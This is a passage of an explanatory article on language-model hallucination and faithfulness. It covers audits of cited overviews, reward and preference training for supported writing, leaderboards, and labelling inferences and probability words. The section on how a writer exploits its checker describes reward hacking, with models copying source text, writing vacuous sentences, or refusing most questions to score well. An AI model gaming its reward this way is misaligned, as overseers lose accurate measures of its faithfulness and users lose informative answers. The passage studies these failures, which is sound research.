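| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi-8B, a small classifier |
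| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The correction allows for HallOumi's own errors. On 100 statements that people had also judged, it accepted 76.1% of the supported ones (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). The true rate can then be estimated:

corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

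With so few human judgements, the 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, but even its upper end is far below 89.0%.

Part of the difference must come from the questions, since support fell as they became more complex. The audits' different rules for comparing claims with sources probably matter too. If an overview cites one page for a dose and another for a side effect but swaps the two links, both claims pass the first audit and fail the second. The second audit's rule better reflects what readers find when they click the link beside a claim. HallOumi was also strict because it read each page in sections and required a single section to support a sentence. An earlier HallOumi evaluation, featured in *The New York Times*, found 67% of statements supported.

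These percentages cover only statements with citations that the program could check. Another 20.8% of the statements in Google's overviews made factual claims without a citation. Some overviews had no citations, more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

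Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better for accuracy and completeness than the rest (correlation 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations. Noise in HallOumi's verdicts could hide a weak relationship, and short questions did show a very small positive one. Another possible explanation is that the model answers largely from memory and finds its citations afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues point out that they cannot establish this from their data. Testing it would require asking the same model the same questions with and without access to the pages.

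## Training a model to write only what its source supports

Checkers and citations help people find unsupported claims that a model has already written. Researchers have also tried to train models not to write such claims.

### Recognising an unsupported claim and not writing one

A checker judges whether the source supports a finished claim, but a writer generates text one word at a time and never has to make that judgment. It mostly picks words that fit the pattern of its training examples, which may themselves contain claims their sources don't support.

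XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles, treats the first sentence of each article as a summary of the rest, although that sentence often contains details found nowhere else in the article. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) asked people whether the articles fully supported 100 of these reference summaries, and only 23.6% of the ratings were "yes". A model that imitates these summaries well learns to add unsupported details, even if it could recognise them in someone else's summary.

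Both of their models were T5-XXL. One was trained on XSum to write summaries, and the other was trained on the entailment pairs in ANLI to check them. The checker rejected 36% of the summaries, so the same kind of network can learn to write unsupported claims or, with different training data, to reject them.

Other results allow a comparison of models as judges and as writers, without retraining for either task. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used several language models to judge summaries from FaithBench. Its method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists how often models with the same names added unsupported content when writing.

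| Model | Balanced accuracy as a judge | Unsupported content as a writer |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 84.0% | 12.5% of answers |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2% | 20.7% |

The better judges were also the more faithful writers, but the comparison covers only four models, and o3-mini-high may have graded its own answers. Judging well did not guarantee faithful writing, since o3-mini-high caught 81% of the unwanted content in FaithBench and still put unsupported content into an eighth of its own answers. A more direct test would have each model judge the sentences it had just written.

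### An entailment score as a reward

Roit and colleagues trained their writer with reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, the NLI checker estimates the probability that the article entails it, and the update makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point so that it doesn't forget how to summarise. Added up over a whole summary, the reward is

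reward = (1 − α) log *P*(entailed | *x*, *y*) + α log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the article, *y* is the summary, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The second term is negative when π is more likely than π₀ to write *y*. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this penalty.

If training finds the best trade-off, each summary's new probability is proportional to

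π₀(*y* | *x*) × *P*(entailed | *x*, *y*)^((1−α)/α)

Suppose a summary that gives the pump's failed seal as the cause gets an entailment probability of 0.3, and one that only reports the seal and the pressure gets 0.9. With α = 0.2, training multiplies the odds in favour of the second summary by 3⁴, or 81. With α = 0.1, the factor is 3⁹, or 19,683. The penalty therefore does little to stop training from suppressing a summary with a low score, or from favouring one that the checker has mistakenly scored too high.

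For each model, three people rated each of 100 summaries and had to answer "no" if a summary had even a slight fault. The table also includes a simpler method that used the checker to remove unsupported summaries from the training data.

| Training | Checker accepts | People accept as supported | People accept as covering the main point | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on XSum | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
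| Ordinary, on filtered XSum | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The reward doubled the share of "supported" ratings that summaries received. The two reward-trained models also differed in how randomly they chose words, so the gap between them isn't due to α alone. The checker was more lenient than the human raters by 37 to 44 points for every model. This difference was about the same for the most heavily trained model as for the original, whereas it should have grown with training if the model had mainly learned to exploit the checker's errors.

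The summaries became shorter, and the share of their words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. Long copied passages remained rare. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries on which the checker changed its verdict during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". Both changes can be good editing, but taken too far they produce summaries with little information. The smallest of three models, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the references.

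### Pairs that differ in one detail

An entailment reward gives the whole summary one score, and the model has to work out by trial and error which words lowered it. Preference training can be more precise. It gives the model two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and the two can be identical except for one unsupported detail:

- *Preferred:* The seal had failed, and on 4 March the pressure fell below 2 bar.
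- *Rejected:* The seal had failed, so on 4 March the pressure fell below 2 bar.

The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The words that come before "and" or "so" have the same probability in both answers, so their probabilities cancel out and the update mostly affects the choice between "and" and "so".

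The preferred answer has to be faithful for this to work. CLIFF, a 2021 method, contrasted reference summaries with copies that a program had damaged. Roit and colleagues had people rate summaries from CLIFF and from their own smallest model. Raters accepted CLIFF's summaries as supported 28.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the other model. The systems differ in several ways, but CLIFF's "good" examples came from XSum, where most references are unsupported.

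### CANOE

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, avoid human labels and existing summaries altogether. Their method, CANOE, starts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as the country that Super Mario comes from. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question for each fact, so a program can check answers against the database entry. The 10,000 training examples are of four kinds:

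- The passage states the answer.
- The answer requires combining up to four facts.
- Unrelated passages surround the relevant one.
- The passage contains a false fact, and the correct response is to repeat it.

The last kind has the same purpose as the false training sentences that Cheng and colleagues used for checkers.

The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns one point for the correct format and one for a correct short answer. To score the long answer, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and prompts the model with the question again. If the model can still find the correct short answer, the long answer earns a point too. Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

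The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The ConFiQA and FaithEval columns give the model's accuracy on questions about passages that contradict common knowledge. The XSum and CLAPNQ columns give the share of outputs in which MiniCheck labeled every statement as supported. CLAPNQ is a set of questions with long answers. Context-DPO trains on pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers, and SCOPE trains on preferences between summaries.

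| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | XSum | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.0% | 64.2% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on CANOE's examples | 70.3% | 43.0% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| SCOPE | 64.6% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 64.9% |

Context-DPO improved performance on the kind of question it was trained on but made performance on FaithEval much worse. CANOE improved performance on every task, including summarization, which it never saw in training. The average gain of 22.6 points that Si and colleagues emphasise is inflated because it counts exact matches. On one dataset, exact matches rose by 71 points while the share of responses containing the right answer rose by only 26, so much of the gain came from learning to answer briefly.

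The score for the long answer is also flawed, because it tests only whether the answer contains what the question asked for and doesn't penalize unsupported additions. If the question is what had failed on the pump, "The seal had failed, which caused the pressure to fall" earns full marks even if the source doesn't support the causal claim.

One published example suggests this matters. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen model replied that the passages didn't mention it. The CANOE version reported that a character in a sitcom episode shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and that this "might be" a common Greek phrase. It then added, without hedging, that people often use the word to express joy. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement. The answer is more useful, but a line from a sitcom doesn't establish what Greeks say, and the untrained model's refusal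 may have been more faithful.

### How a writer exploits its checker

When Si and colleagues removed the long answer and its reward, the model learned to copy bits of the passage instead of writing sentences. GPT-4o's rating of its long outputs fell from 79.7 to 23.5, and the faithfulness score became meaningless.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why this happens. Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts. Let ρ be the share of sentences copied from the source, *s*ᶜ the acceptance rate for copied sentences and *s*ᵃ the rate for sentences the model wrote itself. Then

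reward = *s*ᵃ + ρ(*s*ᶜ − *s*ᵃ)

If the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the others, a model that raises its copying from 40% to 80% raises its reward from 0.86 to 0.92 without getting any better at writing sentences of its own. Human labels in RAGTruth confirm that copied sentences are more often supported, with people marking 1.9% of them as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the rest.

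Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. They call a sentence *vacuous* if the checker accepts it given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
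|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for leaving the starting point | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

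Plain GRPO has the best result in the first column, but its answers were 14 words long and left out much of the correct information. Each penalty stopped one shortcut and encouraged another. A penalty for copying made the model decline nearly two thirds of the questions, because a refusal copies nothing and is hard to call unsupported. DPO increased copying even when both answers in a pair had copied about equally.

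Copying and vagueness leave visible traces, but a writer can also make errors that its checker misses, and these don't lower its score. After the most successful training run by Roit and colleagues, a majority of raters still rejected 39 of 100 summaries. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the checker had accepted most of these 28. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the checker relied on facts about him that it had memorized in training, which would be the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found. The writer has probably memorized many of the same facts as the checker, so training against the checker can't remove these additions.

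### Rewarding only what the model writes itself

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). Each sentence must pass three tests to earn anything:

1. Less than half of its words lie in stretches of five or more words copied from the passages.
2. The checker does not accept it on the basis of the question alone.
3. The checker gives it a probability *p* of more than ½ of being supported by the passages.

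A sentence that passes scores 1 − ln *p* / ln ½, which is 0.58 for *p* = 0.75 and 0.85 for *p* = 0.9. All other sentences score 0. The program then reinforces sentences that score above the average for all sentences in the sampled answers to that question. Ordinary GRPO scores whole answers, so it also reinforces a copied or empty sentence if the rest of the answer scores well.

They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, which had not supplied the reward, judged the sentences that the models had written themselves. In the median case, ASC cut the share of unsupported sentences by 38%, and according to another checker the answers contained 46% more supported sentences. ASC never increased copying, vacuous sentences or refusals. Three other rewards cut errors almost as much (by 31 to 36%),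 but they nearly always increased at least one of these or shortened the answers. One of them, which scored each sentence for support but did not test for copying or vacuity, ended with a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models.

On a set of 250 questions that call for long explanations, people who didn't know which model had written which answer found 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC. This is the best evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on a checker, but it also shows that many sentences are still unsupported.

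Removing either of the first two tests brought back the shortcut that test had prevented. Without the test for vacuous sentences, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. A close paraphrase still counts as the model's own sentence, and ASC detects small additions no better than its checker does.

An overseer may not need fewer copied sentences. A well-chosen quotation is often the safest summary of a maintenance log or a medical record, and Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards suit applications that prefer quotations. Their results are more useful as a warning that an answer can score high on faithfulness while containing very little information.

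### Rewards for more than support

Another counter-measure is to reward usefulness as well. Adding a usefulness score to the score for support lets a model make up for an unsupported claim with good writing. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward model that marks the unsupported parts of an answer, and gives credit for writing only if it finds none. Such an answer earns one point plus a score for writing quality. Any other answer loses points in proportion to how much of it is unsupported. A 100-word summary with three unsupported words would score about −0.03, while one with none would score at least 1, assuming the writing score isn't negative.

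After training with this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers flagged for unsupported content on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and its creative writing improved. However, the reward model used in training also did the flagging, and in a test on human-labelled summaries it had found only 61% of those with unsupported content. A model could reach a rate near zero by making only the kinds of errors that this reward model misses, so a different judge is needed to confirm the improvement.

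*MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses a similar condition for medical questions. The model is rewarded for a correct answer only if the claims behind it are sufficiently supported by their own citations.

Neither condition stops a model from leaving things out. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise the history of an AI agent's work, deals with omissions by testing what can be recovered from the summary. A model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the history, and a judge scores each reconstruction for precision *p* (how much of it the original supports) and recall *r* (how much of the original it recovers). The reward is

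reward = average of (*r* + *p*) over the hidden blocks − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

where λ sets the price of length. "The pump was inspected" would score badly here because nobody could reconstruct the failed seal from it. A summary that blamed the seal should lose precision, since the reconstruction would probably repeat the claim. This seems a better defence against vagueness than a penalty on short answers, which a model can avoid by padding.

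### Learning to say that the source has no answer

Sometimes the source doesn't contain the answer, and the only faithful response is to say so. Whether a model learns to do this depends on how training scores a refusal. Suppose a supported answer earns 1 point, an unsupported one loses *c* points and a refusal scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance that the answer is supported is above *c* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure the answer is supported, and with *c* = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

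A reward that never credits refusals teaches a model to refuse less often. Qwen3.5-9B declined an average of 4.9% of questions across the five datasets before ASC training and 0.2% afterwards. Pham and colleagues found that the trained model also answered more of the questions that the passages could not settle, and their judge preferred the original model's refusals on those questions. They suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

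Such a reward has to distinguish justified refusals from evasive ones, or the model will decline everything difficult, as it did under the penalty for copying. The obvious way to do this is to train on the paired sources that REAL uses for checkers, rewarding an answer when the decisive sentence is present and a refusal when it is missing. Given only the pump log, the model should say that the log gives no cause. If someone adds a line from an engineer's report confirming that the seal was the cause, the model should name the seal.

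A model should only decline to answer the part of a question that its source doesn't settle. If an overseer asks why the pressure fell and the log doesn't establish the cause, the overseer still needs to know that the seal had failed and that two valves were tested.

### Correcting a model without training it

Many organisations use models that they can't retrain. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews methods for this situation, including these:

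| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RARR | searches for evidence on each claim in a draft and revises claims that disagree with it | a revision can change what the draft was meant to convey |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | asks the model questions about its draft, then has it revise the draft | the model checks itself with the same knowledge |
| Context-aware decoding (CAD) | favours words that the source makes more likely | relying more on the source doesn't make an answer truer |
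| Conformal factuality | removes claims whose confidence is below a calibrated threshold | what remains may be uninformative |
| Conformal abstention | samples several answers and declines if they differ too much | the threshold may not suit other kinds of questions |

Revision suits summaries well because a single wrong detail can be fixed without rewriting the rest, but the checker has to find that detail first. The hypothetical checker that flagged 26 of 100 claims would trigger 8 useful revisions and 18 unnecessary ones. Each unnecessary revision may make a correct claim vaguer or introduce a new error, so it seems wise to check revised text again and to keep the original when the evidence is unclear.

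CAD acts while the model is writing. It runs the model with and without the source and scores each candidate word *w* by

score(*w*) = *a* log *p*(*w* | with source) − *b* log *p*(*w* | without source)

where *a* and *b* are weights. This works against facts that the model would have written anyway, such as the date of *Carousel*. It probably does little about the pump's seal. The seal and the pressure are both in the log, so reading the log makes a sentence that connects them *more* likely, and CAD could even favour it.

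Sampling several answers has a similar weakness. Huang points out that agreement among samples from one model is not independent evidence. If the model tends to blame the seal, it may do so in every sample.

Huang's comparison covers what each method needs and where it fails, but does not rank the methods on a common test. Methods that compare a finished claim with the source look most promising for catching plausible but unsupported links between real facts, since the others mainly measure how probable a claim is under the model.

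### Vectara, FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding

Public leaderboards compare how faithfully models write. The best known belongs to Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents. In the current version, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The instructions are to use only the passage, and they include the sentence "Do not infer." Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as errors, but the leaderboard also reports how often each model answered, because a model could lower its error rate by declining difficult articles.

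At the launch in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models, so the ranking now matters mainly because it matched general ability so poorly.

The rates also depend on how accurate HHEM is. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested an open version of it on whole summaries from four datasets and found an average balanced accuracy of 65.8%. The commercial version used for the current leaderboard may be more accurate. Each summary gets a single verdict, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten invented claims, and a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail.

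FaithJudge achieved its aim of higher accuracy on FaithBench. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from at most 68.8% without the annotated examples to 84.0% with them. That figure excludes "benign" additions, which are true or sensible but not in the article. FaithJudge accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. When Tamber and colleagues added a separate "benign" label, FaithJudge applied it correctly to only 10 of the 84. Its leaderboard is therefore a poor measure of how often models add true details that their sources don't contain. Among the models on the 2025 poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.3%.

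FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google, originally used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges and combined their verdicts. Using models from competing companies should limit the effect of any judge favouring its own family, but it doesn't correct errors that all three share. When Tamber and colleagues gave GPT-4o the FACTS instructions, its balanced accuracy averaged 76.6% over their four datasets. With judges of that accuracy, small differences between the top models are very weak evidence that one is better than another.

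### Do reasoning models add more?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, looked bad in Vectara's launch results. DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate above 10%, for example, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked near the top. The FaithJudge poster gives nearly the opposite impression, with rates of 9.8% for R1 and 12.5% for o3-mini-high, compared with around 16% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

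Comparing models that differ in many ways can't settle the question, so Si and colleagues tested two pairs of more similar models. The last column averages the share of fully supported outputs over summaries, simplified texts and long answers.

| Model | Follows passages that contradict common knowledge (FaithEval) | Fully supported outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 57.0% | 77.5% |
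| DeepSeek V3 | 51.0% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.1% | 78.9% |

Reasoning made both models better at following a passage that contradicted what they knew, but it hardly affected how much unsupported material they wrote. The Claude comparison is fairer because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off.

Vectara's longer and more technical articles may reveal a problem that these tests miss. A model that reasons about why the pressure fell is more likely to arrive at an explanation, and may then include it in the summary despite the instruction not to infer. Running the same model with and without reasoning on those articles, at equal summary length, would show whether this happens.

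## Reporting inferences as inferences

A report that contains only what its sources state or entail can leave out the conclusion its reader most needs. Suppose a plant manager reads a summary of a pump log to find out why the pressure fell. The log doesn't establish the cause, but an experienced engineer who read it would suspect the seal. If the summary omits this inference, the manager has to work out the cause alone, without having seen the log.

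The alternative is to keep the inference, label it as one and give the grounds for it. Instead of "The failed seal caused the pressure to fall below 2 bar", the summary could read:

> The log records a failed seal. It also records that pressure fell below 2 bar on 4 March, but it records no cause. *Inference:* the failed seal was probably the cause, because seals hold pressure and the fall came the day after the inspection. A stuck valve could also have caused it, and the log records tests on only two of the four valves.

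A checker can still compare most of this passage with the log, because the sentences about the seal, the pressure and the valves are claims about the log. The rest is an inference from those facts to a cause. It relies on general knowledge about seals, and the manager can now see it and disagree with it.

The label has to make clear that the writer of the summary drew the conclusion, so adding "probably" to the original sentence would not have been enough. "The failed seal probably caused the fall" is a weaker claim, but the log doesn't support it either, because it contains nothing about how likely any cause is. A manager who read only that sentence might think the technician suspected the seal.

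### The rule for US intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies have a rule of this kind, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The National Intelligence University (NIU) traces it to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the directive turned that requirement into standards in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a later version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

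Under the directive, analysts should clearly distinguish the information they started from, the assumptions they made and the judgments they reached. The pump summary would divide like this:

| Category | Meaning in the directive | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying information | the intelligence used in the analysis | The seal had failed. The pressure fell below 2 bar. |
| Assumption | a supposition used to frame or support an argument | Nobody drained the system on purpose. |
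| Judgment | a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions | The failed seal probably caused the fall. |

Analysts should state an assumption when their argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would happen to their judgment if the assumption were wrong, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name findings that would change their minds. For the pump, a stuck valve would be one such finding.

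Under the directive, analysts should also present every judgment that would be useful to the reader, and should not avoid difficult ones just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

To express how likely something is, analysts must use one of two fixed sets of words:

| Probability | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
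| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale stops at 99%, which suits judgments. A claim that the source entails doesn't belong on it at all.

Likelihood, which concerns the event, is also different from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. The directive forbids putting both in the same sentence because readers confuse them. An analyst could write that the seal was probably the cause, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the log is the only source.

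The directive sets a precedent for the format but doesn't show that it works. It contains no data on whether readers understand "probable" as 55–80%, and it relies on annual training and regular reviews of finished reports. A language model can learn to print the label "Inference" far more easily than it can learn which statements need it.

### A probability instead of three labels

The three NLI labels are too coarse for reporting inferences, since "neutral" covers both a likely cause and a baseless guess. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the labels with a probability from 0 to 1 that the claim is true given the source.

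Chen and colleagues took 61,597 pairs from SNLI, about 12% of the dataset. Crowdworkers saw five pairs at a time, each with a slider, and adjusted each answer in light of the other four. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic function converted its position into a probability. This made the scale finer near 0 and 1, where people notice small differences more. Two or three workers rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

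The ratings spread out claims that had previously shared one label. All of these are neutral in SNLI, with the source "A man is singing into a microphone":

| Claim | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

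This is useful information for an overseer, but no cut-off on the scale separates entailed claims from the rest. People gave a probability of 95% to the claim that the man performs a song, though he could be testing the microphone. They gave only 78% to the claim that a boy who hits a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, which SNLI labels as entailed. That label looks like a mistake, and the probabilities help expose it. But a cut-off would fail even with perfect labels. In the raffle with a million tickets, John has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet the source doesn't entail that he loses.

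A probability also doesn't show where the support comes from. "Pumps move fluids" would score near 100% whether the source was the pump log or a cookery book. Chen and colleagues quote an older definition that avoids this problem, under which a source supports a claim if it makes the claim more likely. The claim about the failed seal easily meets this definition, because the log makes it much more likely. So a report can put a number beside an inference to show how strong it is, but the report still needs the label and the grounds.

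The directive's broad bands seem a better choice for summaries than exact figures such as "87% likely", because people's own average ratings vary too much to support that precision. When Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each pair in their development set, the average correlated with the original ratings at only 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. A version of BERT trained on the ratings reached 0.64 (one that saw only the claims reached 0.38), but it also made odd mistakes, such as giving a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast.

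More recent work uses language models to create such pairs. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) prompts a model to write new sources that make a claim more or less likely, for instance by introducing a different mechanism that could explain the same facts. In the pump example, a log that also mentioned a stuck valve would introduce such a mechanism. Training on such pairs should teach a model that an inference depends on which alternatives the source leaves open.

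### "Might", "probably" and "certain"

Labels and probability words help only if models preserve them. Someone who turns "might" into "probably" while shortening a report has strengthened the inference without new evidence.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short prompts about such words. One prompt tells the model that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The answer is no. Ten of the 13 patterns of inference are valid, such as going from "probably" to "might". Three are invalid:

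- from "might" to "probably"
- from "probably" to "certain"
- from "*A* is probable" and "*B* is probable" to "*A* and *B* together are probable"

The third mistake is easy to make in a report with several inferences. If two independent events each have a 60% chance of happening, the chance that both happen is only 36%.

Many models simply preferred one answer. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its weaker side:

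floor = the lower of (accuracy when the answer is yes, accuracy when the answer is no)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

Half of the test questions are negated, which lowers those scores. Accuracy on "Does it not follow that...?" was 29%, and people also find such questions ambiguous because they can sound like an invitation to agree. The table gives results for the questions without negation, which are closer to what a report writer has to get right.

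| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | Floor, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 0.095 |

On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B makes few mistakes. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts about a third of the invalid inferences, and 19 of the 29 models score below 0.5 on one side or the other. Across all the models and questions, answers were correct less often when the step was from "might" to "probably" (45%) than from "probably" to "certain" (68%).

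Small changes in wording also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the third invalid pattern 96% of the time when it concerned two people at one event, but 56% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected nearly all examples of both versions.

Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning or set it to its lowest level where possible, so the figures describe snap answers. Written reasoning greatly reduced errors on syllogisms and would probably help here too, but a model writing a long summary doesn't usually reason about each adverb.

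### Reporting what someone believes

Sources also contain their own inferences. If the technician had written "I think the seal caused the drop", a faithful summary could report that the technician thought so, but not that the seal caused the drop. It should not omit the technician's opinion merely because it might be wrong.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of this distinction. A typical question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is a true or false claim. The answer is yes whether or not X is true.

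Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports on the published study, which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy dropped by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

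The small drop matters more for summaries, because the author of a document is normally a third party to the model. The large drop matters when people ask a model to organise their own notes. A doctor who dictates "I believe the rash is an allergic reaction" needs the record to present this as a belief, even if the model disagrees.

To look for the cause, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models the same 1,000 claims with 18 different openings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. One would expect this pattern if the models were judging whether the user was right, since a user who doubts a false claim is right.

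The models' written reasoning also supports this. In 43% of the sampled responses, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers that followed such a check were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This error resembles attestation bias.

Adding one instruction that forbade fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37%. So the models can do the task, but they often fact-check the claim instead. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models or conversations with more than one turn. They warn that forbidding fact-checking could suppress corrections that users need, which is a reason to do it only when the task is to report what someone else wrote.

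### Limited findings that become general ones

A summary can also drop an inference's limits without adding any facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals and 100 from general science journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

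Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- A finding about particular people becomes a claim about a whole category. Linguists call such claims *generics*, as in "parental warmth is protective".
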